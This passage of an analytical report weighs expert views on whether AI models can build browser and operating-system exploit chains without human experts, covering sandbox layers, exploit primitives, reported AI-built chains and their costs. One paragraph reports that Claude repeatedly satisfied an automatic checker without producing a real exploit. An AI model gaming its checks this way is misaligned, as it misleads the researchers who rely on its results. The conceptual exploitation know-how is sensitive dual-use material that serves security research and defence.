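# Will building exploit chains remain a human bottleneck? Expert forecasts and the points they dispute

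## What an exploit chain is, and what building one without humans would mean

An exploit chain is a series of attacks on one computer or phone in which each attack gets past a barrier that stopped the one before it. Attackers need chains because browsers, phones and operating systems now have several layers of defence, so a single bug no longer gives an attacker control of the machine. Building a chain has long taken a few specialists many months, and the scarcity of these specialists has limited how many chains exist. In 2026, teams working with AI systems cut the time sharply, in one case to six days. Security researchers now disagree about whether specialists will remain the bottleneck or whether AI systems will soon build entire chains on their own.

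A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants, such as running code of their choosing. A vulnerability is a zero-day until the software's maker issues a fix. It is an n-day once someone has disclosed or fixed it, if it still works on machines whose owners have not updated. Each stage of an exploit chain is called a link.

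### Why one vulnerability is rarely enough

Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes the simplest case. One flaw lets an attacker run code inside a browser, but the browser's sandbox, a restricted environment, still blocks that code from the rest of the system. Chrome has two nested sandboxes, and an attack that starts from a web page reaches the inner one before the outer one.

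The attack begins in the browser's script engine, which automatically runs the JavaScript programs in web pages, whoever wrote them. Chrome's engine, V8, translates these programs into fast machine instructions while the page is open. This translation is intricate and a steady source of vulnerabilities. An attacker whose page triggers one usually gains only a primitive, which is a limited power over the browser, such as reading or writing part of its memory.

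V8's own memory sandbox then confines that power. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) explains that most script objects live in a reserved region of four gibibytes, and that V8 records many references between them as positions inside that region. An attacker who controls nearly everything in the region may still be unable to run machine code, and normally needs another vulnerability to get outside it.

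Once outside the region, the attacker controls the renderer, the process that turns a page's content into what the user sees, but is still confined by a second sandbox, which the operating system enforces. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security firm Calif's account of its own Chrome attack, explains that Chrome divides itself into processes and gives each one only the privileges its job requires. The renderer gets the fewest because it handles untrusted content. From there, an attacker can target the more privileged browser process or the kernel (the core of the operating system), or first go through the graphics process, which has more privileges than the renderer but is still restricted.

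Code that escapes the process sandbox runs with the rights of the person using the computer. It can read that person's files and start programs, but controlling the operating system may require another link in the chain. This last step is harder on phones because the operating system also sandboxes every app, so breaking the browser does not by itself give access to other apps' photographs or messages.

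Attackers must also get past mitigations, defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. One of the most common places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know where to write. A chain may need a separate link to find those addresses. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic published in October, describes attacks that an unreleased version of its Claude model built. One example is the attack on Chrome, which had four links. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) gives their order. The first corrupted memory in V8 and the second broke out of V8's sandbox. The third only read memory, to learn the browser process's memory layout, and the fourth ran code outside the process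 sandbox.

A chain that uses more vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily reach further. Dolan-Gavitt's team at XBOW, a start-up that sells AI-driven security testing, needed three to get from a web page to code running outside both sandboxes on Windows. Calif used five and ended in the graphics process, which is still restricted. Chains also get shorter where a defence is missing. Many desktop apps contain their own copy of Chrome, and according to *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, by the security start-up Hacktron, a chain needs three vulnerabilities in apps that leave the process sandbox on and two in the chat app Discord, whose main window runs without it.

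People use "chain" loosely, so from here on *full chain* means only an exploit chain that goes from the attacker's first contact to control outside every sandbox on a default installation. Of the five "attack chains" Anthropic published, the Chrome one fits this definition best. The Safari attack broke the separation between websites, so a malicious page could read a user's cookies and browsing history, but as described it stayed within the browser. The Windows attack crashed machines without running code on them. The Android attack extracted photographs from a locked Pixel 9, but the attacker had to be holding the phone. The Linux attack let the attacker take full control of a server over the network, but only if the server was running one particular service.

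### The work that goes into a chain

Someone must first choose a target: a product, a version, and a part of the code worth searching. Calif's team considers this the decisive step in its project. Its researchers chose what material to give Google's Gemini model, asked for a shortlist of exploitable flaws, and argued through the candidates one by one. Requesting and debating the shortlist belong to the next stage, finding vulnerabilities, which is what most people have in mind when they hear that AI "finds bugs".

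The builder of an exploit chain has to judge which vulnerabilities fit together, because each link is useful only if it provides the capability that the next one needs as its starting point. To manage this, XBOW's team ran parallel searches for each barrier, prepared backup routes, and fixed in advance what each stage would pass to the next, so that it could swap one component without rebuilding the others.

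The next task is to turn each vulnerability into primitives, such as the ability to read and write memory reliably. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests AI models on known V8 vulnerabilities, grades this work in 16 steps because crashing a program and taking control of it require different skills. A crash proves that the flaw exists, but turning it into reliable memory access takes much of the skill.

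Joining the links comes next, and it can fail even when every link works separately. Calif's team had a working attack on V8 running alone in a developer's test program and left Claude to move it into the real browser, which lacked one convenience of the test program. Claude tried many strategies but never found a replacement for it. When a researcher gave it a four-word hint, it solved the problem at once. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a similar gap between models. Cloudflare, a network company that Anthropic had invited to test its Mythos Preview model, ran other leading models through the same set-up. Those models found a fair number of the same flaws and described them well, but stopped before combining them.

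An exploit chain that works once on the builder's own machine may still crash on most others. Reliability is the share of attempts on real targets in which an exploit works without a crash. It depends partly on observability, which is how much of the target's internal state the builder can see while testing. Builders can see a great deal on their own computers but very little on a stranger's. Calif had a complete demonstration at the beginning of May 2026, then spent a couple more weeks, on and off, raising the chain's reliability to nearly 100 per cent in its own tests. Claude and OpenAI's Codex did nearly all of that tuning, while the researchers specified the reliability they wanted and checked the result.

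Laboratory demonstrations leave out the delivery stage. IT-Online's *Chrome zero-day exploit used in active attacks* (2025) relays the antivirus company Kaspersky's account of a real operation in March 2025. The attackers joined at least two exploits and sent them through personalised e-mail invitations to a political forum, with links that worked only briefly so that defenders would have little to examine. This partly worked, as Kaspersky recovered the exploit that escaped the sandbox but not the one that came before it. Delivery may also require further skilled labour to adapt a working exploit to each new victim. In *php2shell*, the start-up Hacktron gave five AI models a working exploit for web servers and asked them to adapt it to a different site. Two succeeded, in about three and a half and six hours, and the other three failed, one of them after more than 20 hours.

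### A scale of human involvement

Whether an AI system built a chain "autonomously" depends on who did the labour and who made the decisions in each of these pieces of work. In XBOW's project, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the source code, tested ideas and developed the exploits. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged results, redirected searches and decided which components to join. The agents therefore did most of the labour, while people made most of the decisions. Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile* reports Dolan-Gavitt's remark that a good deal of human expertise and judgement went into the project, along with the warning that nobody should expect a model to repeat the attack without specialists.

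Hacktron's experiment with Claude Opus needed a different kind of human help. Its researcher chose Discord as the target and supplied known vulnerabilities, but didn't teach the model anything about exploitation. He spent about 20 hours over a week noticing when the model was going in circles, ending hopeless sessions and steering it back on track. Anthropic claims to have needed the least human help. According to ITHome's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战*, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude an initial prompt, and Claude then found the vulnerabilities and wrote the exploits by itself. These cases suggest four levels of human involvement.

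| Level | What people still do | Nearest reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Lead every stage and hand the model pieces of the work | Calif: three part-time people, about three months |
| Directed | Choose targets, divide the work, judge results and pick the links to join | Dolan-Gavitt: six days, about $40,000 in model charges |
| Rescued | Choose the target, then step in when a run stalls | Hacktron: one week, $2,283, about 20 hours of help |
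| Unaided | Give one instruction and receive a finished chain | Anthropic's Chrome attack, on the company's own account |

The levels describe human involvement and do not rank the results. XBOW's directed chain, for example, crossed more barriers than Hacktron's rescued one, and on a far newer browser. A single project can also span several levels. Calif's researchers vetted every candidate flaw by hand but left the reliability work to the models.

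The boundary between "rescued" and "unaided" is the hardest to draw. In a later test, described in Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, the strongest setting of GPT-5.6 Sol took three days and "limited nudges" to get from a list of V8's security fixes to running code in the renderer. The help was slight, but a person had laid out the three stages in advance, and watched two other models get stuck and stopped them. Part of the model's success came from its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, checks and helper agents. In this test, 74 helper agents did roughly 70 per cent of the investigation. People have to write a scaffold but can then reuse it without further work, so it seems fair to leave it out when counting the help that one chain received.

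The evidence for the unaided level is weaker than the claim. Mynavi News describes Anthropic's results in one place as possible with little human intervention and in another, paraphrasing the company, as possible with none, which are different levels on the scale. Anthropic says that Google assigned 62 identifiers to the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported in Chrome and fixed them all. This is good evidence that the flaws were real, but it doesn't show who did the work. According to Mynavi News, Google's release notes credit some of the finds to Anthropic's researchers and Claude together. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* cautions that Anthropic published the results itself, that nobody outside the company can use the model, and that nobody has independently repeated the results. Anthropic also sells Claude, including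 to security teams, and benefits if people think defenders need it.

### How the starting conditions change the claim

Two models can work equally unaided and do very different amounts of the job. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave the model a virtual machine and an automatic checker and let it work on its own. But the model started with a known vulnerability and an input that already triggered it, and it attacked a stripped-down copy of Firefox's script engine that lacked some of the browser's protections. The researchers ran the test about 350 times, with varied hints that pointed to different parts of the code. They say the result was not a full chain.

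Each of those conditions reduces the work. Starting from a known vulnerability removes the search for one. Starting from a patch, the maker's fix for the flaw, removes most of that search, since the patch shows where the mistake was. Lee and Brumley's test takes this middle position, supplying the patch and a short description but no working attack. Only starting from nothing, as in XBOW's project, includes finding zero-days and judging which ones can be combined.

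Switching off a mitigation removes barriers, so the chain needs fewer links. Lee and Brumley object that tests that do this measure a different ability, and they leave V8's defences on in their own. Their test still covers only the script engine, so a perfect score would not require escaping the process sandbox. Using an old version of the target has a similar effect to switching off a mitigation. Discord's copy of Chrome was nine major versions behind when Hacktron attacked it, so flaws that had been fixed in newer versions still worked.

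Hints reintroduce human judgement, and their length is a poor guide to their value. Calif's four-word hint took a researcher a few seconds to write, but only someone who understood the obstacle could have written it. Lee and Brumley therefore run some models both with and without coaching to measure the effect of the help separately.

Repetition is harder to classify. If a model succeeds in a handful of 350 attempts and a program can recognise the successes, the failures use computing time but no expert's attention. Otherwise, somebody has to read the failures. Ben Asher and colleagues also had to strengthen their checker several times because Claude kept finding ways to satisfy it without producing a real exploit. That took skilled human work, which is easily overlooked when a result is described as "without human intervention".

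### What makes a stage a bottleneck

A human bottleneck is a stage whose pace depends on the supply of skilled people and not on computing power. Whether a stage qualifies depends on how much expert time it still needs once everything else takes little effort, so it need not be the stage that takes the most effort today.

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four took six to nine months to build a Chrome full chain. Nine months for four people is 36 expert-months, where an expert-month is one specialist's work for one month. Suppose, for illustration, that joining the links takes 24 of those expert-months and all the other stages take 12. If experts are the only scarce input, the number of chains a fixed group of them can build rises by a factor of the old expert time per chain divided by the new.

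| Case | Expert-months per chain | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 24 + 12 = 36 | 1 |
| Everything except joining becomes free | 24 | 36 ÷ 24 = 1.5 times |
| Joining falls to 2 months, the rest stays as it was | 2 + 12 = 14 | 36 ÷ 14 = about 2.6 times |
| Joining falls to 2 months, the rest becomes free | 2 | 36 ÷ 2 = 18 times |

An AI system that finds vulnerabilities and does everything else except the joining, all without human work, thus raises output by only half. A surge in newly found flaws therefore need not bring a similar surge in chains. The third row shows that even a twelvefold reduction in the work of joining does little while people still do everything else by hand. Output rises sharply only when both parts shrink. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as the remaining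 parts allow.

How the 36 months divide is uncertain and surely varies with the target, so the pattern of the multiples matters more than their exact values. XBOW's own figures hint at how far the total has fallen. Calendar time dropped 30- to 45-fold, from between six and nine months to six days. That reduction should be discounted somewhat, because the "before" figure is the company's estimate and the team had already spent two months on an earlier Chrome chain, from which it presumably learned something reusable. Calendar time also differs from expert time, because parallel agents can shorten a project without reducing the work of the people who direct them.

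### Three questions that people confuse

People arguing about AI and exploit chains often conflate three questions: whether AI can build a chain at all, whether it can do so without human help, and whether the need for human experts still limits how many exist.

Evidence from outside the AI companies shows that an exploit chain for Chrome can be largely AI's work, at least with experts in charge. Google paid XBOW $250,000 for one, the first full-chain reward under rules Google introduced in April 2026. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) confirms that Google has fixed all three vulnerabilities in the chain.

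For now, the only evidence that AI can build a full chain from scratch, without human help, against a default installation is Anthropic's account of its own unreleased model. XBOW never claimed to have worked without experts, so someone can accept everything it reported and still doubt Anthropic's account.

The number of chains built can change without any change in whether a model can build one unaided. If every chain still needed a specialist, but only for two working days, no chain would be built unaided. Yet four people who once took nine months to build a single chain would have time for more than 350 in the same period, though they would probably run short of suitable vulnerabilities or computing budget first. Conversely, a model might build one chain alone, at great expense and against an easy target, while experts went on building nearly all the others.

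The supply of experts can change too. Calif says that the researcher who found all the vulnerabilities in its chain had almost no background in browser research before the project. It also says that the AI "needed experienced hands to aim it", so general security skill evidently still mattered. But if a capable newcomer to browsers can now do what only a browser specialist could do before, the bottleneck eases even though every chain still involves a human.

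## The view that chain building is becoming a matter of computing power

Some exploit developers expect computing power to replace skilled people as the limit on how many exploits exist. The security researcher Sean Heelan made this case in January 2026 in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He urged readers to assume that the limit on states and hacking groups will soon be "their token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ". Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies charge by the token, so token throughput is roughly the amount of model work an organisation can afford in a given period. Heelan didn't claim to be certain, but he thought it better to prepare for this future needlessly than to meet it unprepared.

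### Why exploit building suits automated search

Heelan calls a task "industrialised" when the only limit on completing it is how many tokens an organisation can use. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools and acts on the results over many steps, must be able to search for a solution without a person's help. The search also needs a fast, accurate automatic check.

Exploit building meets both conditions unusually well. The builder can install the target software on a private machine, where an agent can run, inspect and crash it as often as necessary. Checking an exploit is also easy, because a working one makes a program do something it otherwise couldn't. In some of Heelan's tests, the agent had to make a script interpreter start a second program, which then contacted the checker over the network. The interpreter had no network functions, so a connection proved that the exploit worked.

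This search can also happen offline. An agent can fail thousands of times on a private copy of the target, using up only tokens, and the attacker then uses the one attempt that succeeded. Inside a company's network, however, one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan therefore says his results are less informative about breaking into networks, moving between machines and stealing data.

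Heelan suggests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running, as an indicator for those tasks. It has a similar constraint, since one mistake can delete a live database. If companies start selling agents that do this job with general-purpose models, he would take it as a sign that the same models can handle more of an intrusion. In January he knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

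For an exploit chain, the dividing line falls late in the work. Builders can find vulnerabilities, turn them into primitives and join the links on their own machines, but delivery and the final proof that the chain works on a stranger's computer must happen elsewhere. If Heelan is right, computing power could replace most of the labour described so far and still leave people to do these last steps.

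### The QuickJS experiment

Heelan tested the idea on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of his agents, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had found a zero-day vulnerability in it, so there was no published exploit for the models to copy. He gave the vulnerability to agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and set six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as opening a command shell or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

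Heelan capped each run at 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 on Opus 4.5, and gave each agent ten runs. The agents solved most of the challenges in less than an hour.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a chosen text to a chosen file with a full set of mitigations on. The program's code and data sat at unpredictable addresses, the processor would not run data as code, and further checks, one of them in hardware, restricted the order in which the program's instructions could run. A sandbox stopped the program from starting a command shell, and Heelan had removed QuickJS's functions for handling files. GPT-5.2 succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost nearer $150. He hadn't seen the solution written down anywhere, though he suspected professionals knew it.

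Heelan himself acknowledges two limits. First, QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the script engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times simpler. He infers that models will probably manage the larger engines soon, but says nobody can be sure without using the tokens to test them. Second, the exploits relied on known gaps in the defences, not on a new, general way to defeat any of them. The second limit weakens his forecast only slightly, because human exploit developers mostly rely on the same gaps.

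A third limit, which matters more for exploit chains, is that every exploit in the experiment started from the same vulnerability and none had to carry control from one process into another. Heelan uses "exploit chains" to mean the sequence of steps inside one exploit. His agents showed that they could turn a vulnerability into primitives and then into a working exploit, but they never had to work out which of several vulnerabilities could be combined.

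His evidence that using more tokens produces more results is suggestive. As the scenarios got harder, additional tokens kept producing solutions, and his budget ran out before the models reached their limit. He also cites OpenAI's bug-finding project Aardvark, which had reported finding more and better bugs as it used more tokens. On this basis he made a prediction that anyone with the equipment can check. He was "almost certain" that an agent on either model could produce working exploits for the built-in software of a great many routers and internet cameras in less than a week. He also asked AI companies to publish how many billions of tokens they had used to attack the Linux kernel and Firefox, and how many exploits resulted, even if there were none.

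### Pedhapati's hill-climbing argument

Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron went further in July 2026. In the company's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, he called exploit development "largely a solved problem" given "a stronger base model" and enough inference compute (the computing power used to run a trained model). He had changed his mind since April, when he spent about 20 hours getting Claude Opus out of dead ends and then listed six weaknesses that models still had to overcome, including guessing instead of checking and failing to recover from a bad idea. Most of these did not show up in the July run, which cost $1,596.89 in tokens. Hacktron's business is finding vulnerabilities with AI, so it gains if people believe him.

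His reason is that exploit building suits hill climbing, a search method that keeps each change that gets closer to the goal and discards the rest. Many intermediate states lie between a first crash and full control, and an agent can test whether it has reached each one. The agent therefore only has to find the next useful state at each step, rather than write the whole exploit at once.

These intermediate checks could greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose an exploit has five stages, and each attempt at a stage has a one-in-ten chance of success. An agent that can check only the finished exploit needs all five stages to succeed at once, which happens about once in 100,000 attempts. An agent that can check each stage and keep what works needs about ten attempts per stage, or 50 in total. Real attempts are not independent and real stages are not equally hard, but the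 reduction is large under almost any similar assumptions. This is why a moderate budget can be enough for a task that looks hopeless as a whole.

The calculation doesn't hold if the model has no chance of completing one of the stages, because extra attempts then achieve nothing. Something like this happened in Pedhapati's own test, where GPT-5.6 Sol on its medium setting kept returning to approaches that had already failed. The three failures in Hacktron's php2shell test suggest the same problem. This is presumably why Pedhapati asks for a stronger model as well as more compute. His forecast therefore depends on further progress by AI companies, which an attacker can't buy the way they can buy computing time.

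Hill climbing also requires someone to know which intermediate states are worth reaching, and Pedhapati supplied that knowledge by setting out the stages. He calls the result a full Chrome chain, but his account includes no escape from the process sandbox around the renderer. In a chain built from scratch, a link that passes its own test may still not work with the next one, so an agent that keeps every apparent gain may have to abandon days of work.

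Pedhapati also notes that scores on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test, rise with the money spent on each model. He attributes this to trying more ideas at each stage. Because better models often cost more, his explanation is reliable only if the expensive and cheap runs used equally good models.

Other exploit developers who have used the same tools disagree with him. In the same month, Calif's team described the human as "the captain" and the AI as "the steering wheel", and left reasoning and verification to people.

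### Anthropic's account of April 2026

Heelan and Pedhapati both extrapolated from partial attacks, whereas Anthropic's researchers reported results on complete, fully defended software. When Anthropic (2026) announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, gave the technical evidence. One browser exploit chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. On Linux, nearly a dozen exploits chained two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

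Only a month earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic had concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. When the researchers repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

The scaffold fits Heelan's view of a search that grows with spending, because covering more of a program's files took more tokens but hardly any more human work. The researchers put the target program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many agents in parallel, each starting from a different file, and began with the files Claude had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another agent then reviewed the reports.

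A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. The run that found the most serious one cost less than $50. That figure is easy to misread, because nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw, and anyone who wanted it would have had to pay for the whole search.

The researchers say Mythos Preview did some of the work unaided. On FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw in a file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gave complete control of the server over the internet, with no human help after the first request. An outside security firm had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw only with human guidance. But this attack needed just one vulnerability, because the defences that would normally have stopped it did not apply to that part of the code.

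A test on Linux gives better evidence that the model can chain vulnerabilities without human help. The researchers gave it a list of 100 known vulnerabilities, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. They then asked it to write an exploit for each one that would give an ordinary user full control, using additional vulnerabilities where one wasn't enough. More than half of these attempts succeeded, again with no help after the prompt. However, the model didn't have to find the flaws itself, and the two exploits the researchers published required a permission that most well-defended machines don't grant.

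People contributed more to the browser attacks. For several browsers, the model found the primitives and combined them into a first exploit by itself. The researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". In one case, this produced an attack that read other websites' data. In another, they added a sandbox escape and a further exploit so that a web page could write to the operating system's kernel. They don't say who suggested the extra links or how often the model needed correcting. Elsewhere in the document, they count a browser sandbox escape among the exploits the model wrote autonomously, but they withheld the details, so readers can't tell whether this was the same attack.

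Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but it could not exploit any of them remotely because of the kernel's layered defences. It also found a flaw that let a program inside a virtual machine corrupt the host computer's memory, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

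More than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet, so the researchers withheld most of the evidence. They published cryptographic fingerprints of the documents instead. These will let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had the documents in April, but they can't show how much of an exploit the model wrote.

### The five attacks of October 2026

In its second account, dated 27 October 2026, Anthropic credited an unreleased research model with five "attack chains". The table is based on the summary in The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), with details from other press reports.

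| Target | What the attack achieved | What it required | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Ran a program outside the browser's sandbox within seconds | One visit to a web page, on a default installation | Chrome 156, 20 October |
| Safari | Read data from other websites where the user was signed in | One visit to a malicious page | iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2, 29 June |
| Android | Copied photographs and other data from a locked Pixel 9 | The phone in hand, connected over USB | Google has fixed it, according to Anthropic |
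| Windows | Crashed a server, and kept it down by repeating the attack | A server that answers requests in HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's protocol | April |
| Linux | Ran commands with full control, with no login and no action by a user | A server that accepts multipath TCP, which spreads one connection over several network routes | 15 October |

Only the Chrome and Linux attacks let someone run code on a remote machine. The Windows crash demonstrates much less chain-building skill. According to Mynavi News, the Safari attack could also send requests to other sites as the signed-in user.

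ITHome reports that the Linux attack took 53 minutes, 48 to find where the kernel sat in memory and five to run commands. These figures appear to measure how long the finished attack takes to run, not how long the model needed to build it.

The Linux result matters most to the argument about computing power. By April, thousands of scans with Mythos Preview had produced no remote exploit against the Linux kernel. By October, Anthropic had one, from a different model. If the later model made the difference, the limit in April was the model's ability, and more tokens alone might not have helped. The comparison is imperfect because the October attack used a newly found flaw and worked only on servers with one uncommon feature. Still, the result fits Pedhapati's two-part condition better than it fits a forecast based on token throughput alone.

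The Chrome findings concern a different part of the problem, the supply of links. Of the 62 vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported, all rated high or critical, 13 could get code out of the sandbox and 21 could help an attacker take over the renderer, according to Kumari. If the two groups don't overlap, there are 13 × 21 = 273 possible pairs of a renderer flaw and a sandbox escape. Many pairs would fail, since the flaws may affect different versions of Chrome or provide the wrong primitives, and V8's own sandbox may require another link. Anthropic presented one finished Chrome chain, perhaps because joining the parts remained difficult or because the company wanted only one demonstration.

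A rival's work makes the abundance of flaws more believable. According to Kumari, OpenAI says its researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8 and more than ten in WebKit, the engine inside Safari. However, those claims don't include a finished browser chain.

### What people contributed to the October results

Anthropic's researchers chose the five targets, wrote the opening prompts and gave the model materials to work with. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude concatena exploit reali*, the Android work included tests on a physical Pixel 9. For Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish, the researchers supplied the program files and tools for taking them apart. They asked the model to reconstruct the relevant component as readable code and check its conclusions against the original. If the researchers also chose that component, they did part of the search themselves.

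None of this is exploit development in the narrow sense. A competent engineer could set up the phone and tools once and reuse them for later attacks. Choosing the target takes more judgement, but an organisation that already wants to attack Chrome doesn't need an expert to choose it.

The Hacker News notes that Anthropic describes "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" without saying what a person did at each step between the first prompt and the finished attack. This omission matters because "little" could cover an engineer restarting a stalled run or a specialist giving a hint as decisive as Calif's. The researchers also had the expertise to help, as Carlini and colleagues say that their team has extensive experience with exploits of this kind.

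There is no failure rate either. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw in April, Apple released its fix in June, and the Linux and Chrome fixes came in October, so the five attacks probably come from months of work. A list of successes doesn't show how many other targets were attacked without success, or how much computing power went into them. Heelan had asked for this information, specifically the number of tokens spent on a hard target and the number of exploits produced.

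Mynavi News reports that Anthropic ended its account by claiming that anyone can now develop such exploits without human intervention. Anthropic then invited security teams to apply for access to its commercial models. The results don't support a claim about "anyone", since nobody outside Anthropic can use the model that produced them. The nearest support is an April anecdote from Carlini and colleagues, who report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues don't name the targets or say whether any of those attacks combined several vulnerabilities.

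### What the software makers confirm

Root.cz objected that nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the October results. The software makers' own records partly address this objection, more fully for some targets than for others.

The records are strongest for Chrome and Safari. Google credits "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude" with specific fixes in its release notes, though not all 62. Apple also credits Anthropic and Claude in its notes.

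The public record confirms a flaw in Windows but does not show who found it. According to Mynavi News, the record places the flaw in the part of Windows that handles web requests, whereas Anthropic describes a flaw in the handling of QUIC, the network protocol beneath HTTP/3. The two parts work closely together, so the descriptions may refer to the same flaw. The Linux flaw has a public identifier and a fix in the kernel, although Linux distributions have been uneven in passing that fix on to users. The Hacker News could not find a public record of a fix for Android.

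Even the best of these records covers only part of the claim. Software makers list vulnerabilities one at a time, so a release note can show that four flaws in Chrome were real but not that anyone combined them into a chain, and Anthropic's central claim is about combining them. Read literally, "assisted by Claude" means that the researcher found the flaws and the model helped him, but that may just be how Google credits people who use tools.

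Outsiders with enough technical detail could check whether the chain works by rebuilding the attack on an older copy of Chrome and seeing if the Calculator opens. To find out how much of it the model built alone, they would need a complete record of the original session or access to the model for a fresh attempt.

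## The view that chains still depend on expert judgement

Other exploit developers accept that models now do most of the labour but still expect chains to need experts. In their view, an expert decides which lines of work deserve another day and recognises when two unrelated flaws can be combined. A program can check whether an exploit works, but it can't easily check whether a half-finished idea is worth pursuing, or whether a weak primitive will become valuable once someone finds the right flaw to combine it with. Automated search works best when feedback comes quickly, and feedback on these decisions comes late.

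An invented example shows how much this judgement could save. Suppose a team has 20 candidate flaws for each of three barriers, and testing one combination costs $500 in model charges. Testing all 8,000 combinations (20 × 20 × 20) would cost $4 million, while an expert who could narrow them to ten would reduce the cost to $5,000. The real gap would be smaller, because a sensible agent would test pairs first and drop the bad ones early. Even so, computing power can replace judgement at a price, so a team that needs an expert on a small budget may not need one on a larger budget.

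### XBOW's Chrome chain

XBOW decided at a staff meeting in January 2026 to try to break Chrome, according to The Hacker News. Its first full chain took two months. It built the second, which won Google's $250,000 reward, between 2 and 7 August. Its agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $40,000.

The chain used three zero-days in three different parts of Chrome. The first gave the attacker control of memory inside V8's own sandbox. The second turned that control into a single write outside that sandbox, and the third turned the write into code running outside the process sandbox. The victim only had to load a web page. In Dolan-Gavitt's demonstration, a page open in the beta version of Chrome started the Windows Calculator. XBOW estimated, according to Playtech, that the attack could have reached about a billion people who use Chrome on Windows before Google fixed the flaws.

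The second link shows why it matters to recognise which flaws fit together. A single write to memory is a weak primitive, and a researcher looking at that flaw alone might have set it aside. It was valuable here because exploiting the third flaw required only that one write. XBOW's researchers made the final decision about which parts to join, but Dolan-Gavitt does not say in the post whether a person or an agent first noticed that these two flaws could be combined.

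People also decided to split the search into five campaigns rather than ask one agent for a finished exploit. The campaigns were a broad hunt for vulnerabilities, one for each of the three stages, and one for integration. As the campaigns ran, people challenged the agents' results and redirected searches.

One version of the chain nearly failed when XBOW discovered that Google already knew about one of the flaws. The researchers had planned a backup, so they replaced that flaw and kept the rest of the chain. Google's prior knowledge mattered more to someone seeking a reward than it would to an attacker, who can use a known flaw until the fix reaches users.

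It is less clear who finished the exploit code. Dolan-Gavitt writes that agents "developed exploit stages", while The Hacker News credits the agents with the first drafts, which implies that somebody revised them. The Hacker News also reports that Dolan-Gavitt alone built the awarded chain with the agents, although his own post refers to XBOW's researchers in the plural. He left the chronology and the details of how the agents were managed for a conference talk at the end of October.

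The reward confirms that the chain was valuable to Google, but not that a person would have needed AI to build it. Risky Business reports that Google had already paid $250,000 to a researcher known as Micky, who reported an escape from Chrome's sandbox in April 2025. Micky said he got the idea from an earlier Chrome flaw that attackers had used that March. Experts often find new flaws this way, by recognising a mistake they have seen elsewhere.

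Some press coverage left out XBOW's people. Antipov's (2026) Russian headline, *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows*, said that XBOW's AI had assembled the chain by itself. This contradicts Dolan-Gavitt's warning, which Playtech took from The Register, against expecting a model to repeat the attack without specialists. His warning deserves some weight because XBOW would have gained more publicity by claiming full autonomy, but the warning concerns one project with one model and is not a forecast.

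### Calif's Chrome chain

Calif's account gives more detail on where the models failed. Its three part-time researchers found their first flaw, in Chrome's graphics process, at the beginning of March 2026, and the V8 flaws about a month later. They had working exploits for the renderer within two weeks of finding the V8 flaws, and a reliable version of the whole chain by the first week of June. Google paid them $117,000 in rewards.

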